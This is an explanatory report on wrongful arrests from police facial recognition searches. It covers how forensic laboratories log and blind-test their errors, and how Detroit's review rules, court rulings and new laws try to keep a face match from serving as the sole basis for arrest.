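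In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, a single reviewer accepted 134 innocent people as matches and rejected 506. A list of wrongful arrests could include only those of the 134 whom later checks also failed to clear, so it would not show how many innocent people the reviewer had rejected.

The list also overrepresents people with strong alibis. Richardson had time cards and Lipps had bank records. An innocent man who lives near the scene and was home alone may have nothing to show a prosecutor. If he pleads guilty, the search will appear to have found the right person. Evidence that clears the suspect is therefore probably easier to find in the known cases than in wrongful arrests generally.

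Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. This is consistent with tests in which some algorithms produced more false matches for Black people, but it could also reflect whom police search for and whose photographs are in the databases they use. Telling these explanations apart would require records of all searches, including those that led to no arrest.

No one can calculate the rate of wrongful arrests, because the total number of wrongful arrests is unknown and most of the country has no available count of arrests made from face searches. If half of all cases become public, the 15 on the ACLU's national list imply a total of about 30, or 150 if only one in ten does. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York police made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years. If 1% of those were wrongful, that would be about 29 people, almost twice the ACLU's national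 total. The ACLU lists one New York case, which could mean that such errors are very rare or that most remain unknown.

Police in Western Australia have published the kind of figures that American departments would need, though theirs are for live cameras that scan passersby. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports more than 905,000 faces scanned and 209 alerts, eight of them incorrect. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned. It was 3.8% of alerts, which is the rate that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

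## How do laboratories and police find and record their errors?

Laboratories find errors through routine checks, complaints and chance, and the better ones log what they find. Logs can't include errors that nobody noticed, so a laboratory needs test cases with known answers to estimate how many it misses. Houston's crime laboratory hides such tests among its real cases. Police units that run facial recognition searches have published very little from either error logs or tests of this kind.

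### What an error log has to contain

Suppose a reviewer picks an innocent man from a candidate list, and a second reviewer rejects the match. If the unit keeps only its final results, the file will show a search that found nobody, and no one could later discover that the first reviewer made a false match, or why. Supervisors need a log of more than final results to learn from such errors.

| Entry | What a supervisor can find out from it |
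|---|---|
| The probe, the gallery and the search settings | Whether poor images or loose settings lead to more errors |
| The full candidate list, with ranks and scores | Whether the right person was on it, and whether reviewers favor the top |
| Each person's conclusion, written before seeing anyone else's | Who made the error, and whether the second check was independent |
| Any disagreement and how it ended | Whether evidence or seniority settled it |
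| The final outcome and the evidence for it | Whether the match was right |
| The cause | What to change |
| How far the error got | Whom to tell |

Some of these entries were missing in the cases described earlier. The examiner in the Robert Williams case wrote up only the comparisons that produced leads, and the FBI's verifier in the Mayfield case left no notes.

The final outcome is the hardest log entry to complete, because proof may take years and usually comes from outside the unit. An arrest or a guilty plea doesn't prove that a match was right, so the log should list the match as unresolved until independent evidence confirms or refutes it.

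The last entry separates near misses from errors that reached an investigator. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, a study of Dutch hospitals, defines a near miss as a serious error that could have caused harm but did not, either by chance or because someone intercepted it. That definition also works here. It helps to log which of the two it was, because a safeguard worked if a second reviewer rejected the wrong man, but not if he escaped investigation only because the detective was on vacation.

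Laboratories are less likely to investigate near misses than actual failures. Heavey, Turbett and colleagues (2023) surveyed 16 quality managers at government forensic agencies in Australia and New Zealand for *Management and disclosure of quality issues in forensic science*. On average, 92% of those who would log an actual failure said they might look for its underlying cause. For near misses, the average was 74%. Fifteen of the 16 would log a correction to a reported result, but only 11 would log a problem exposed by an internal test. Only two said their agency had a glossary for such problems, and one said their agency did not use the word "error". Counts from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare.

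### The Dutch DNA register

The most detailed public figures come from the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch government's forensic laboratory. Kloosterman (2014) describes its error register in *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors in the Forensic DNA Typing Process*. Any employee can file a notice from any workstation, and the institute promises not to assign blame. The notice records the cause of the problem, the number of samples affected, the correction, and whether the improvement is in place. The biology department's quality manager sorts the notices into categories and grades the actual and potential harm of each problem.

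From 2008 through 2012, staff filed 2,190 notices for 472,127 DNA analyses, or about one for every 216. The notices include 62 compliments, mistakes by outsiders and harmless typing errors, so this ratio is not an error rate. About 1,480 of the notices concerned problems in the laboratory's own casework.

| Cause | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | 617 | 42% |
| Contamination | 427 | 29% |
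| Sample mix-up | 145 | 10% |
| Technical problem | 122 | 8% |
| Other or not yet known | 171 | 12% |

The quality manager graded 286 of these problems as potentially harmful and impossible to repair. Investigation showed that 111 had done no harm. In 158 cases, the laboratory had already disclosed the damage in its original report. Another 14 required a revised report, and the effect of the last three was unknown.

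The register contains 21 wrong results that reached prosecutors, the most serious kind of error. Three were false matches, 14 were missed matches, and four involved both. Some of the 21 must have come from problems that the laboratory had graded as repairable, since only 14 of the 286 led to a revised report. The seven recorded errors that involved a false match amount to one for every 67,000 analyses, though the true rate could be higher because some errors may have gone undetected.

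In 13 of the 21, the laboratory work was correct, but someone misinterpreted or misreported the result. More accurate equipment would not have prevented these errors.

Finding out what happened to the people involved is harder. At the justice minister's request, two outside professors reviewed all 1,900 notices from 1997 through 2010. De Knijff and Lindemans (2011) report in *Meldingen als teken van kwaliteit* ("Notices as a sign of quality") that 200 of the notices led to a corrected report. Five of the 200 may have involved a match to the wrong person, but none of those five led to a wrongful arrest or conviction. Another 17 may have involved a missed match, and in five of those 17 the reviewers could not tell whether someone had escaped prosecution. In one, the laboratory failed in 2006 to match a suspect to a cigarette butt from a 2003 burglary and discovered the match only in 2009.

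*Error Rates in Forensic DNA Analysis* (Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak, 2014) is less reassuring. It states that a very small number of errors found after reporting had severe consequences, which could include a guilty person going free. Its data run through 2012, two years beyond the professors' review.

The laboratory caught the contamination before it reported a result in 372 of the 386 contamination notices in the professors' review. The laboratory keeps an *elimination database* of DNA profiles from its own staff and from police, so that it can recognize their DNA in a crime sample. In ten of the 14 late discoveries, a search of this database revealed the source of the contaminating DNA only after the report had gone out. From March 2008 to the end of the review period, no contamination by staff went unnoticed until after the report.

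There seems to be no similarly detailed analysis of later years. Kleuskens (2015), then the institute's head of quality assurance, said in *Forensic Science Quality Management* that the institute published all its notices every year. But its annual report for 2025 (NFI, 2026) gives a caseload of about 40,000 and no count of notices. The Nederlandse DNA-databank (2024), which manages the elimination database, leaves that database out of its annual report for 2023 and shares the figures with the agencies involved.

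### Why more recorded errors can mean fewer real ones

The number of errors in a log depends on how many errors people make and how many they notice. If a laboratory makes N comparisons, gets a share e of them wrong and notices a share d of its errors, it will log

R = N × e × d

errors. The laboratory knows R and N but not e or d, so it cannot work out its error rate from the log alone.

For example, suppose a laboratory makes 10,000 comparisons a year, gets 0.5% of them wrong and notices 20% of its errors. It makes 50 errors and logs 10. The next year, it makes the same number of comparisons but halves its error rate and notices 60% of its errors, so it makes 25 and logs 15. It logs 50% more errors than the year before, even though the number it fails to notice has fallen from 40 to 10.

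The Dutch figures rose for similar reasons. Around the start of 2010, managers told staff to report every administrative error, however trivial. Clerical notices rose from 25 in 2009 to 92 in 2010, while all other notices barely changed, from 367 to 381 per 100,000 analyses. In 2011, the laboratory adopted a more sensitive DNA method, and contamination notices rose from 72 to 158. Of these, 102 concerned control samples, which laboratories process alongside the evidence partly to reveal contamination. The institute also logs each error in the year someone finds it, so a review of old cases raises the current year's count.

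The newspaper De Telegraaf went to court to obtain the register and reported "hundreds of errors" in DNA analysis. The public saw only the totals, and members of parliament demanded an explanation. A laboratory that had not recorded its errors would have avoided the scandal. To keep staff reporting errors, an expert group convened by NIST recommends in *Forensic DNA Interpretation and Human Factors* (2024) that managers treat them as a chance to learn, not as grounds for punishment.

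Comparisons between laboratories have the same weakness. Kloosterman and colleagues conclude that quality failures at the NFI were about as frequent as in medical laboratories, where published rates range from 0.31% to 0.61% of tests. The laboratories may be equally accurate, or they may only notice and log problems about equally often.

### Disguised fingerprint cases in Houston

Blind quality control avoids this problem because whoever makes up a test case knows the right answer. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this. Its quality division, which is separate from the examiners, makes up a crime with a real street address, a police case number, and a victim or suspect whose name comes from a fake-name website. The center has also entered staff members' fingerprints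 in the county AFIS under false names.

For a fingerprint case, volunteers touch a clean surface, sometimes twisting their fingers to distort the print. The quality staff lift the prints with tape and send them through the police property room as ordinary evidence. Some officers have agreed to let the center submit requests in their names.

Examiners sometimes recognize that a case is a test. Some early test forms had suspiciously neat handwriting, so the quality staff began writing with their other hand. One firearms examiner correctly guessed that a case was a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Anyone who spots a test case wins a Starbucks gift card, and a wrong guess costs $1. By the end of 2018, staff in six disciplines had completed 901 test cases and recognized 51 of them as tests. Examiners had recognized one of the 107 fingerprint comparison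 tests.

CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* reports results for 376 latent prints in 144 cases. The examiners made no false identifications, but they found no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in AFIS. Software rated the quality of 373 prints, and the results varied widely with quality.

| Print quality | Prints | Correct | Missed match | Inconclusive |
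|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 133 | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 114 | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 126 | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

When AFIS had listed the right person, examiners overlooked the match only twice. In the other missed matches, about 150 in all, the right person was not on the list. AFIS ranked the source among its top ten candidates for 41.7% of the prints, compared with about 53% expected from the prints' quality. CSAFE suggests that how examiners use the system may be part of the problem.

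These missed matches also make the absence of false identifications more meaningful. When AFIS failed to list the source, every candidate was wrong, as in a target-absent search, and the examiners rejected all of the roughly 150 such lists. By the formula used earlier for second examiners, the true rate of false identifications on such lists could still be as high as 2%. The center also runs these tests only in the county database, to keep them out of state and federal systems, so the results do not show how examiners handle the closer look-alikes in a national search.

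Hundl and colleagues report that staff completed all 901 cases satisfactorily, but a fingerprint case counts as satisfactory even if AFIS did not list the source. That is a fair way to judge an examiner, but a laboratory that published only its pass rate would have hidden the missed matches. A burglary victim would care about the performance of the whole system, including AFIS.

Blind testing takes a long time to show that an error is very rare. A laboratory needs about 3,000 test prints without a false identification to conclude with 95% confidence that such errors occur on fewer than 0.1% of prints. Houston would need about 20 years at the pace of this study, though several laboratories could pool their results. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a program needs at least two full-time staff. Australian and New Zealand police agencies published a model for such programs in ANZPAA's *Double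 Blind System Testing* (2019). But Gardner and Neuman (2023) note in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* that laboratories have been slow to adopt blind testing.

### Blind tests of firearms examiners

Houston's firearms examiners also made no outright errors, but they often reached no conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 disguised cases with 570 determinations. Nobody could establish the right answer for 12 of the determinations, and another 29 concerned items too poor to compare. The rest were comparisons of bullets or cartridge cases.

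| True answer | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 | 0 |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 | 0 |

Neuman and colleagues do not count an inconclusive result as an error, because a damaged bullet may not have enough marks for any conclusion. The center had also deliberately included difficult items. But an examiner who answers "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is hard will rarely be wrong, so the zeros are weak evidence of accuracy on hard comparisons. An inconclusive result is also a kind of failure for someone whose gun a database search has wrongly linked to a shooting, because it does not refute the link. Examiners gave inconclusive results in 74% of the comparisons between different guns.

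Two examiners had to agree on each result, so the tests measure the whole procedure. In one case, the first examiner called a comparison of two bullets inconclusive, while the second concluded that they came from the same gun. After discussing the distorted marks, they settled on inconclusive. The bullets had come from the same gun, but the section's manager agreed that they were too damaged to support that conclusion.

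Dutch examiners did well on a smaller test. In 2015 and 2016, the national police submitted 21 made-up cartridge case comparisons to the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) as real cases. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) reports that all 53 conclusions pointed in the right direction, including the 22 that concerned different guns. With only 22 such conclusions, the true rate of misleading ones could be as high as 13%. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier series of only ten tests.

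The tests in 2015 and 2016 used only cartridge cases, which are easier to compare than bullets. In Houston, 22% of cartridge case comparisons were inconclusive, compared with 62% for bullets. Dutch examiners also report how strongly the marks support a common source, so they can report weak support where a Houston examiner would call the comparison inconclusive.

### What should follow a discovered error

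The laboratory first has to correct the result and tell everyone who relied on it. All 16 quality managers in the survey by Heavey and colleagues said their agencies disclosed records of quality problems to outsiders. Fewer than half said they disclosed them with the case results. The rest waited for a request, which a defendant who does not know about an error has no reason to make. Some agencies left the decision about disclosure to the analyst.

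Since October 2023, forensic units in England and Wales have had to tell a government regulator about failures that could lead to a miscarriage of justice. An American accreditation body requires laboratories to report an unexpected proficiency test result within 30 days. As Heavey and colleagues describe them, neither rule ensures that a person affected by an error finds out about it.

The laboratory then needs to find out why the error happened, through *root-cause analysis*. "Human error", the most common cause in the Dutch register, needs further explanation. If a clerk types the wrong name, the underlying cause may be that the clerk has to retype names. De Knijff and Lindemans recommended barcodes and automatic data transfer for this reason.

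A disguised case in Houston exposed a similar mistake. The form for a made-up drug case had a box ticked for fingerprint work on the packaging, and both the supervisor and the analyst missed it. The center then had the technicians who deliver the evidence look for the tick too. A third person will catch some of these oversights, but a form that created the request automatically would have removed the cause.

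When a laboratory finds an error, it should recheck earlier work by the same person or system, which may contain similar errors. Starting with cases that resemble the known error is better than checking a small random sample. The FBI did this after the Mayfield case, when it rechecked single prints matched through a database. If an examiner has made 300 identifications and three are false, a random sample of 30 will miss all three about 73% of the time. The examiners who do the recheck should not know the original conclusions.

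### The Webster palm print

Incomplete records make a possible error hard to investigate, as an inquiry in Texas showed. In 2001, someone murdered Josephine Herbert in Houston and left a palm print, apparently in blood, on a metal pole near her body. Police examiners compared it with the prints of several suspects, including Joseph Webster, and identified no one. Ron Smith & Associates, a company that handled Houston's fingerprint work, also did not identify Webster in 2010.

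In 2013, a DNA database search produced hits to Webster and another man, and police asked the company to compare the palm print again. Its examiner obtained a better print of Webster's palm and identified him, and a second examiner verified the match. A jury convicted Webster in 2016.

Webster's public defenders later complained to the Texas Forensic Science Commission, the state's forensic oversight body. According to the commission's *Final Report on Complaint*, a fingerprint specialist working with the defenders had sent the images, without case information, to an independent examiner and to the Houston Forensic Science Center. The blind examination was inconclusive. The company objected to the quality of the images, and the commission found that better ones existed.

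The commission then hired its own expert, Glenn Langenburg, who examined the palm print many times. He noticed different features on different occasions, even in the same image. He found that the print did correspond to Webster's palm, but thought examiners could differ over how to describe the correspondence.

The inquiry therefore did not establish whether the identification was right. The change in 2013 could have come from the better print of Webster's palm, from knowledge of the DNA hit, or from both. Notes on the features of the crime scene print, made before anyone looked at Webster's, would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The file also contained no record of the comparison by the company's project manager, although she was the only member of its staff who testified.

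The commission concluded that the palm print had needed blind verification because the print was difficult and important to the case, and because the DNA hit could have influenced the examiner. It could not rule on negligence because state law does not give it that power over fingerprint comparison. A useful review would cover other Houston cases in which the company changed its conclusion to an identification after a DNA hit.

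### What face-search units record

Accredited laboratories must have a procedure for handling faulty work. Heavey and colleagues note that facial comparison is hard to standardize because the images and software change quickly and agencies use them for different purposes. An unaccredited police unit may have no outside body asking to see its errors.

Little public information exists about these errors, though Western Australia's figures on wrong alerts from live cameras are an exception. Detroit publishes figures on its searches, but counts of searches and leads cannot show how many leads were false unless someone records the outcome of each lead.

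There seems to be no published evidence that the people who produce leads are routinely told when those leads turn out to be false. The examiner in Robert Williams's case said she never heard back from Detroit police. Without such feedback, a unit may hear of a false match only from a lawsuit or a newspaper, and its reviewers cannot learn from their mistakes.

Police could fix part of this by having detectives send a short form to the search unit when they close a lead. The form would record whether independent evidence had confirmed the match, refuted it or left it open. The unit would still not learn about innocent people who were never cleared.

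Disguised searches could help measure those errors. A unit could film volunteers who are not in its gallery and submit the images as ordinary probes. Any candidate that a reviewer accepted would be a false match. Quality staff would have to intercept each result so that no detective investigated someone for a crime that never happened.

Such a test could be much smaller than one for fingerprints if face reviewers make more errors. Suppose reviewers accept about 20% of wrong candidates, close to the rate for untrained volunteers on the hardest pairs. Fifty disguised searches would then produce about ten false matches, enough to estimate that the true rate is between roughly 11% and 33%.

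## Do rules requiring human review change what investigators do?

Officers have often arrested people because of a face match despite warnings that a match is "only a lead." Rules that require a specific step, such as finding other evidence before a lineup, look more promising. Detroit has some of the strictest rules, but its police now run so few face searches that the absence of confirmed new wrongful arrests is weak evidence that the rules catch false matches.

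### Warnings and required steps

A warning about how to regard a match leaves officers to decide what to do next. A rule can instead require a specific step, such as having a second examiner sign off on the match, showing a supervisor other evidence before a lineup, or sending the prosecutor the search report. Anyone reading the file can then check whether the officer took that step.

In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning, according to a 2024 letter from the ACLU of Maryland. The officer responsible for Nijeer Parks's arrest in New Jersey had a notice stating in capital letters that the lead was not probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest. The detective behind the arrests of Robert Williams and Michael Oliver in Detroit had a similar notice. These cases show that an officer can read the warning, have a witness pick the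 same face and treat the investigation as complete, but they don't show how many other officers heeded the warning.

Vague policies make this easier. Clare Garvie's 2022 study for Georgetown Law found few, if any, policies that specified how much corroboration officers needed or how independent of the search it had to be, according to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement Use*.

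### Three sets of rules in Detroit

Detroit police began using face recognition in 2016 and had no policy on it until September 2019. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) limited searches to violent crimes and serious home invasions. A second examiner and a supervisor had to sign off on any match before the detective received it. Under the policy, the result was an investigative lead, and detectives had to keep investigating.

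The department's *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024) concluded that its policy would have prevented Robert Williams's arrest. That is probably right, but mainly because the theft of watches was not a violent crime, so the policy would have barred the search. A reviewer at the Michigan State Police had already approved the match, so a second reviewer might not have changed the outcome.

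Porcha Woodruff's arrest in February 2023 was a better test, because her case involved a carjacking and the policy allowed the search. The review required by the policy took place, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The software returned 73 candidates, and an investigator chose Woodruff. An analyst reviewed his choice, and the unit's manager confirmed it. The next day, the victim picked Woodruff from a lineup. The detective requested a warrant the day after that, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

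The court's chronology lists no other evidence against Woodruff before the lineup, but it does include a clue that pointed to someone else. A man police had arrested in the stolen car said the woman in the picture was a Facebook friend called Trinidad, the same name the victim had given. The face recognition policy did not require any of the five people who approved the match or the warrant to ask whether the detective had followed up that clue.

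In August 2023, the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) added requirements for making an arrest or requesting a warrant after a match. Detectives had to establish probable cause by other means and get written approval from two commanding officers. But the policy listed eyewitness testimony among those other means, so a witness who picked a look-alike from a lineup could still supply the evidence detectives needed.

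Robert Williams's settlement closed that gap in June 2024. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) includes the new rules in full.

| Stage | 2019 policy | 2023 changes | 2024 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a match | Two examiners and a supervisor sign | No change | No change |
| Before a lineup | No evidence rule in the face recognition policy | No evidence rule in the face recognition policy | A supervisor confirms that independent, reliable evidence links the person to the crime |
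| Before an arrest or warrant request | Further investigation | Probable cause from another source, and approval from two commanders | Evidence beyond the match and any lineup, and approval from two commanders |
| If prosecutors file charges | No disclosure rule | No disclosure rule | The prosecutor receives the search reports |

Several of the 2024 rules address what went wrong in Williams's case. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup, and officers may not tell the witness about the face search. The search report must include the number of other photographs of the candidate in the database and the date each was taken. A reader can then ask why the software matched an old license photograph but not a current one.

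Another rule bars lineups from including the photograph that the search returned. It would not have protected Woodruff, because the court found that the lineup contained a different photograph. Detroit's police chief, however, said that the detective had used the one from the search, according to Biometric Update.

The settlement also directs officers to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect, so an innocent look-alike found by a face search can resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the lineup. Protecting that person therefore depends mostly on the evidence police gather before the lineup.

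The rules still don't require the second review of a match to be blind. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2024) describes how an analyst finds a candidate, a second analyst reviews the result and a supervisor then approves it.

### Nine searches in 2025

Detroit's use of face recognition has fallen sharply. The 2020 figures below come from BridgeDetroit, a local news site. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and the 2025 figures, which cover the year up to December 28, come from the department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

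| Year | Searches | Possible matches or leads | Share of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | about 69 | 60% |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 39% |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Facial recognition searches by Detroit police peaked at 136 in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. The nine searches in 2025 concerned three murders, three robberies and three assaults or nonfatal shootings, and only one led to a named candidate. Reviewers may have become more demanding, or the images may have been worse, but with nine searches the result could also be chance.

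The department attributes the decline to the policy changes it made after the settlement, but those changes cannot explain all of it. Even if every search in 2024 took place before the court entered the settlement at the end of June, the average for those six months would be 4.5 a month, compared with 8.5 a month in 2023. So the decline had already begun, perhaps because of the 2023 changes, the lawsuits or the publicity.

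Detroit has had no confirmed wrongful arrest from a face search since Woodruff's, but police ran only 36 searches in 2024 and 2025, which probably would have led to none under the old rules either. In 2020, 2021 and 2023 combined, police ran 353 searches, and one led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the chance of no wrongful arrests in 36 searches would be about 90%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single arrest, and some wrongful arrests take years to become public.

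That record has one disputed exception. Detroit police arrested LaDonna Crutchfield in January 2024 on suspicion of attempted murder, and she says officers told her that face recognition had identified her. The police say they did not use it and found her through a partial license plate, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest*.

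If the rules have prevented wrongful arrests in Detroit, they have probably done so mainly by discouraging searches. That protects innocent people too, but it also produces fewer correct leads. The department told BridgeDetroit that it doesn't know how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can weigh the two effects.

The department's form has boxes for each of the two commanders to approve or deny an arrest or warrant request, so the department could count the denials and publish the total. That would help show whether the approvals are more than a formality. By spring 2026, the department had finished the audit of past cases that the settlement required, but it could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

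### The Kentucky ruling

A department's policy does little for someone already in jail unless a court will hold the officer responsible. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against a Florence police detective go ahead.

The case began in August 2024, when a man with a fake Texas driver's license tried to cash a suspicious check at a bank in Florence. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an Argentine account of the ruling, security cameras had a clear view of the man's face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a frame through face recognition software, which returned a mugshot of Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. He concluded that both showed Osorio, for reasons that aren't in the record.

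Kilmer then swore that he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he remained in custody for 15 days. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he had been at work in Nebraska when the man tried to cash the check.

According to the complaint, ID Tech reports, Florence police policy already allowed officers to use face recognition for leads but not to establish a suspect's identity by itself. Judge S. Chad Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Meredith saw good reason to think that Kilmer would not have gotten a warrant if he had fully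 explained how he identified Osorio.

The judge did not rule that Kilmer broke the law, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. A judge deciding whether to end a case this early has to assume that the plaintiff's version of the facts is true.

Woodruff lost her suit in August 2025. The reporter Ed White writes in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the judge called her arrest troubling but found that her lawyer had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. Her lawyer said he would appeal. Unlike in the earlier case, a witness had picked Woodruff from a lineup. Neither decision binds other judges, but together they suggest that an officer who arrests on a match alone risks having to pay damages, and that adding a lineup may remove that risk. Detroit's 2024 rules are stricter, since they don't allow an arrest based only on a match and a lineup.

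Courts can also penalize officers for hiding a face recognition search. In January 2025, a Cleveland judge threw out evidence in a murder case because the search warrant request had not mentioned face recognition. The request also left out that the software had returned people other than the suspect, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. A rule like Detroit's, which requires officers to attach the face recognition report to any warrant request, would give the judge that information before deciding whether to issue the warrant.

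### Indiana's lineup law and Europe's two-person rule

Indiana has made one of the required steps state law. Since 2026, police there who use face recognition to identify a suspect may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence to support a belief that the person committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues, who quote the law, think such a rule might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests.

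The lineup rule would have applied to four of the six cases described earlier, those of Robert Williams, Woodruff, Robert Dillon and Jalil Richardson. Police reportedly held no lineup for Angela Lipps or Kimberlee Williams, so it could not have helped them. The quoted wording also doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be. An officer might argue that living near the scene is enough, although many innocent people also live nearby.

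One advantage of a state law over a department's policy is that it applies to every police force in the state. West Fargo's policy against relying on a match alone did not stop the neighboring Fargo department from pursuing Lipps. In Michigan, Detroit's settlement does not bind other local forces, which can ask the state police to run searches.

The European Union's AI Act covers an earlier stage, the review of the match. Article 14(5) applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by searching for a face in a database. Before an organization acts on an identification, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm it. This appears to rule out a joint sign-off, but the article does not explicitly require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion.

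The article's two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This allows governments to drop the requirement for the searches most likely to end in an arrest. The article was originally due to apply from August 2026. Biometric Update reports that EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems, including those covered by this article.

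### Training and compliance

A review rule can't guide officers who haven't been taught it, and some departments have no rule at all. The Reno police had no policy on face recognition when Officer Richard Jager arrested Jason Killinger at a casino in 2023. Jager testified in January 2026 that an arrest based on a face recognition match required corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He also said he had made up to hundreds of arrests based on the casino's matches.

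When Killinger's driver's license contradicted the match, Jager phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could settle the question. A rule requiring a supervisor's approval would therefore have changed nothing unless it also specified what evidence the supervisor should demand.

Training could have given both men a reason for doubt. Biometric Update reports that a former guard has sworn that up to half of the casino's alerts were false, while the casino's security director put the figure at around 10%. Even at 10%, an officer who had made hundreds of these arrests would probably have detained dozens of the wrong people, unless other checks cleared them first. Killinger's lawyers have asked the court to hold the city liable for failing to train its officers.

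Under Detroit's settlement, detectives must be trained on why matches fail and what the rules require, and officers who request a search must confirm that they have completed the training. This is different from training in face comparison. For that, a scientific working group recommends six months of supervised full-time training for reviewers and two years for examiners, according to Security Management. There seems to be no published test of whether courses like Detroit's change what detectives do after they receive a match.

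Data on compliance are also limited. The Detroit Police Department recorded no searches that violated its policy in 2025. That count is self-reported and covers only searches, so it does not show whether detectives had independent evidence before each lineup or arrest.

### Stricter rules or no searches at all

Civil liberties groups want police to stop using face recognition but have also negotiated rules for its use. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls any police use "deeply problematic" but describes Detroit's policies as the best in the country for departments that insist on using face recognition. Ramis Wadood, an ACLU lawyer, welcomed the fall in the number of Detroit's searches but told BridgeDetroit it "should be zero". More than 20 American jurisdictions had banned police use by 2024, according to the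 ACLU of Maryland.

The argument that warnings have failed is strong, but it counts against warnings more than against required steps. Woodruff's case is better evidence for a ban, because the required reviews took place and still failed to catch a false match. A rule requiring independent evidence before a lineup might have prevented her arrest, but Detroit did not have that rule yet, and there have been too few searches since then to test it.

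The Michigan State Police say a ban on face recognition would force examiners to analyze images manually, making investigations slower and more expensive. Two researchers at Georgia State University have also pointed to lower homicide rates where police use the technology. In 2020, there were 8.09 homicides per 100,000 people in those places and 9.81 elsewhere. Places that adopt face recognition may differ from others in wealth, police numbers and much else, so the gap doesn't show that the technology prevented any killings.

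Garvie wrote in 2022 that ending the use of face recognition in criminal investigations may be the right step if nobody can establish scientifically valid safeguards against error and bias. The evidence needed to judge the safeguards does not yet exist. Collecting it would mean measuring how many false matches get past them, for example by running test searches disguised as real ones.

Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, rejects a complete ban on police use of face recognition because it would give up considerable benefits, and instead proposes requiring police to get a warrant. This would limit which crimes justify a search, as Detroit's policy already does. But the judge would authorize the search before there was a candidate to assess, so a false match would still have to be caught by a reviewer or through evidence police gather before an arrest.

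## Which decides the outcome, the system's accuracy or the procedure around it?

In the example of 1,000 searches, using an algorithm that ranks culprits higher protects very few innocent people, because the culprit is missing from the gallery in most of the searches that go wrong. A strict threshold or a thorough follow-up investigation removes about nine in ten of the innocent suspects. But a strict threshold loses few culprits only if the software is accurate and the images are good, so the outcome of a burglary case with poor camera footage depends more on the follow-up. Figures from live cameras fit this pattern, though no field study has separated the effects of software and procedure.

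### Changing one thing at a time

The software's top candidate is the culprit in 360 of the 1,000 searches and an innocent person in 640. If one reviewer accepts 67% of the true matches and 20% of the false ones, 241 culprits and 128 innocent people remain under suspicion. The 20% figure is close to the 21% that untrained volunteers accepted on the hardest pairs. The first row shows this case, and each later row changes one thing about it.

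| Change | Innocent people still suspected | Culprits still suspected | Share of leads that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: one reviewer | 128 | 241 | 35% |
| Software ranks the culprit first in 99% of target-present searches, not 90% | 121 | 265 | 31% |
| Second reviewer, independent of the first | 26 | 162 | 14% |
| Second reviewer who tends to make the same errors | 77 | 201 | 28% |
| Follow-up investigation | 13 | 229 | 5% |
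| Threshold | 13 | 193 | 6% |

All of these figures rest on assumptions. The independent second reviewer accepts 20% of the innocent people the first reviewer accepted, and the non-independent one accepts 60%, a correlation of 0.5 in the earlier formula. The follow-up clears 90% of innocent people and wrongly clears 5% of culprits. The threshold removes 90% of the wrong top candidates and 20% of the right ones.

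Better ranking helps innocent people least. Even software that always ranked the culprit first when the culprit was in the gallery would return a wrong person in the 600 searches where the culprit was absent, and the reviewer would accept 120 of those matches. Such software would still find more culprits, which is a good reason to buy it.

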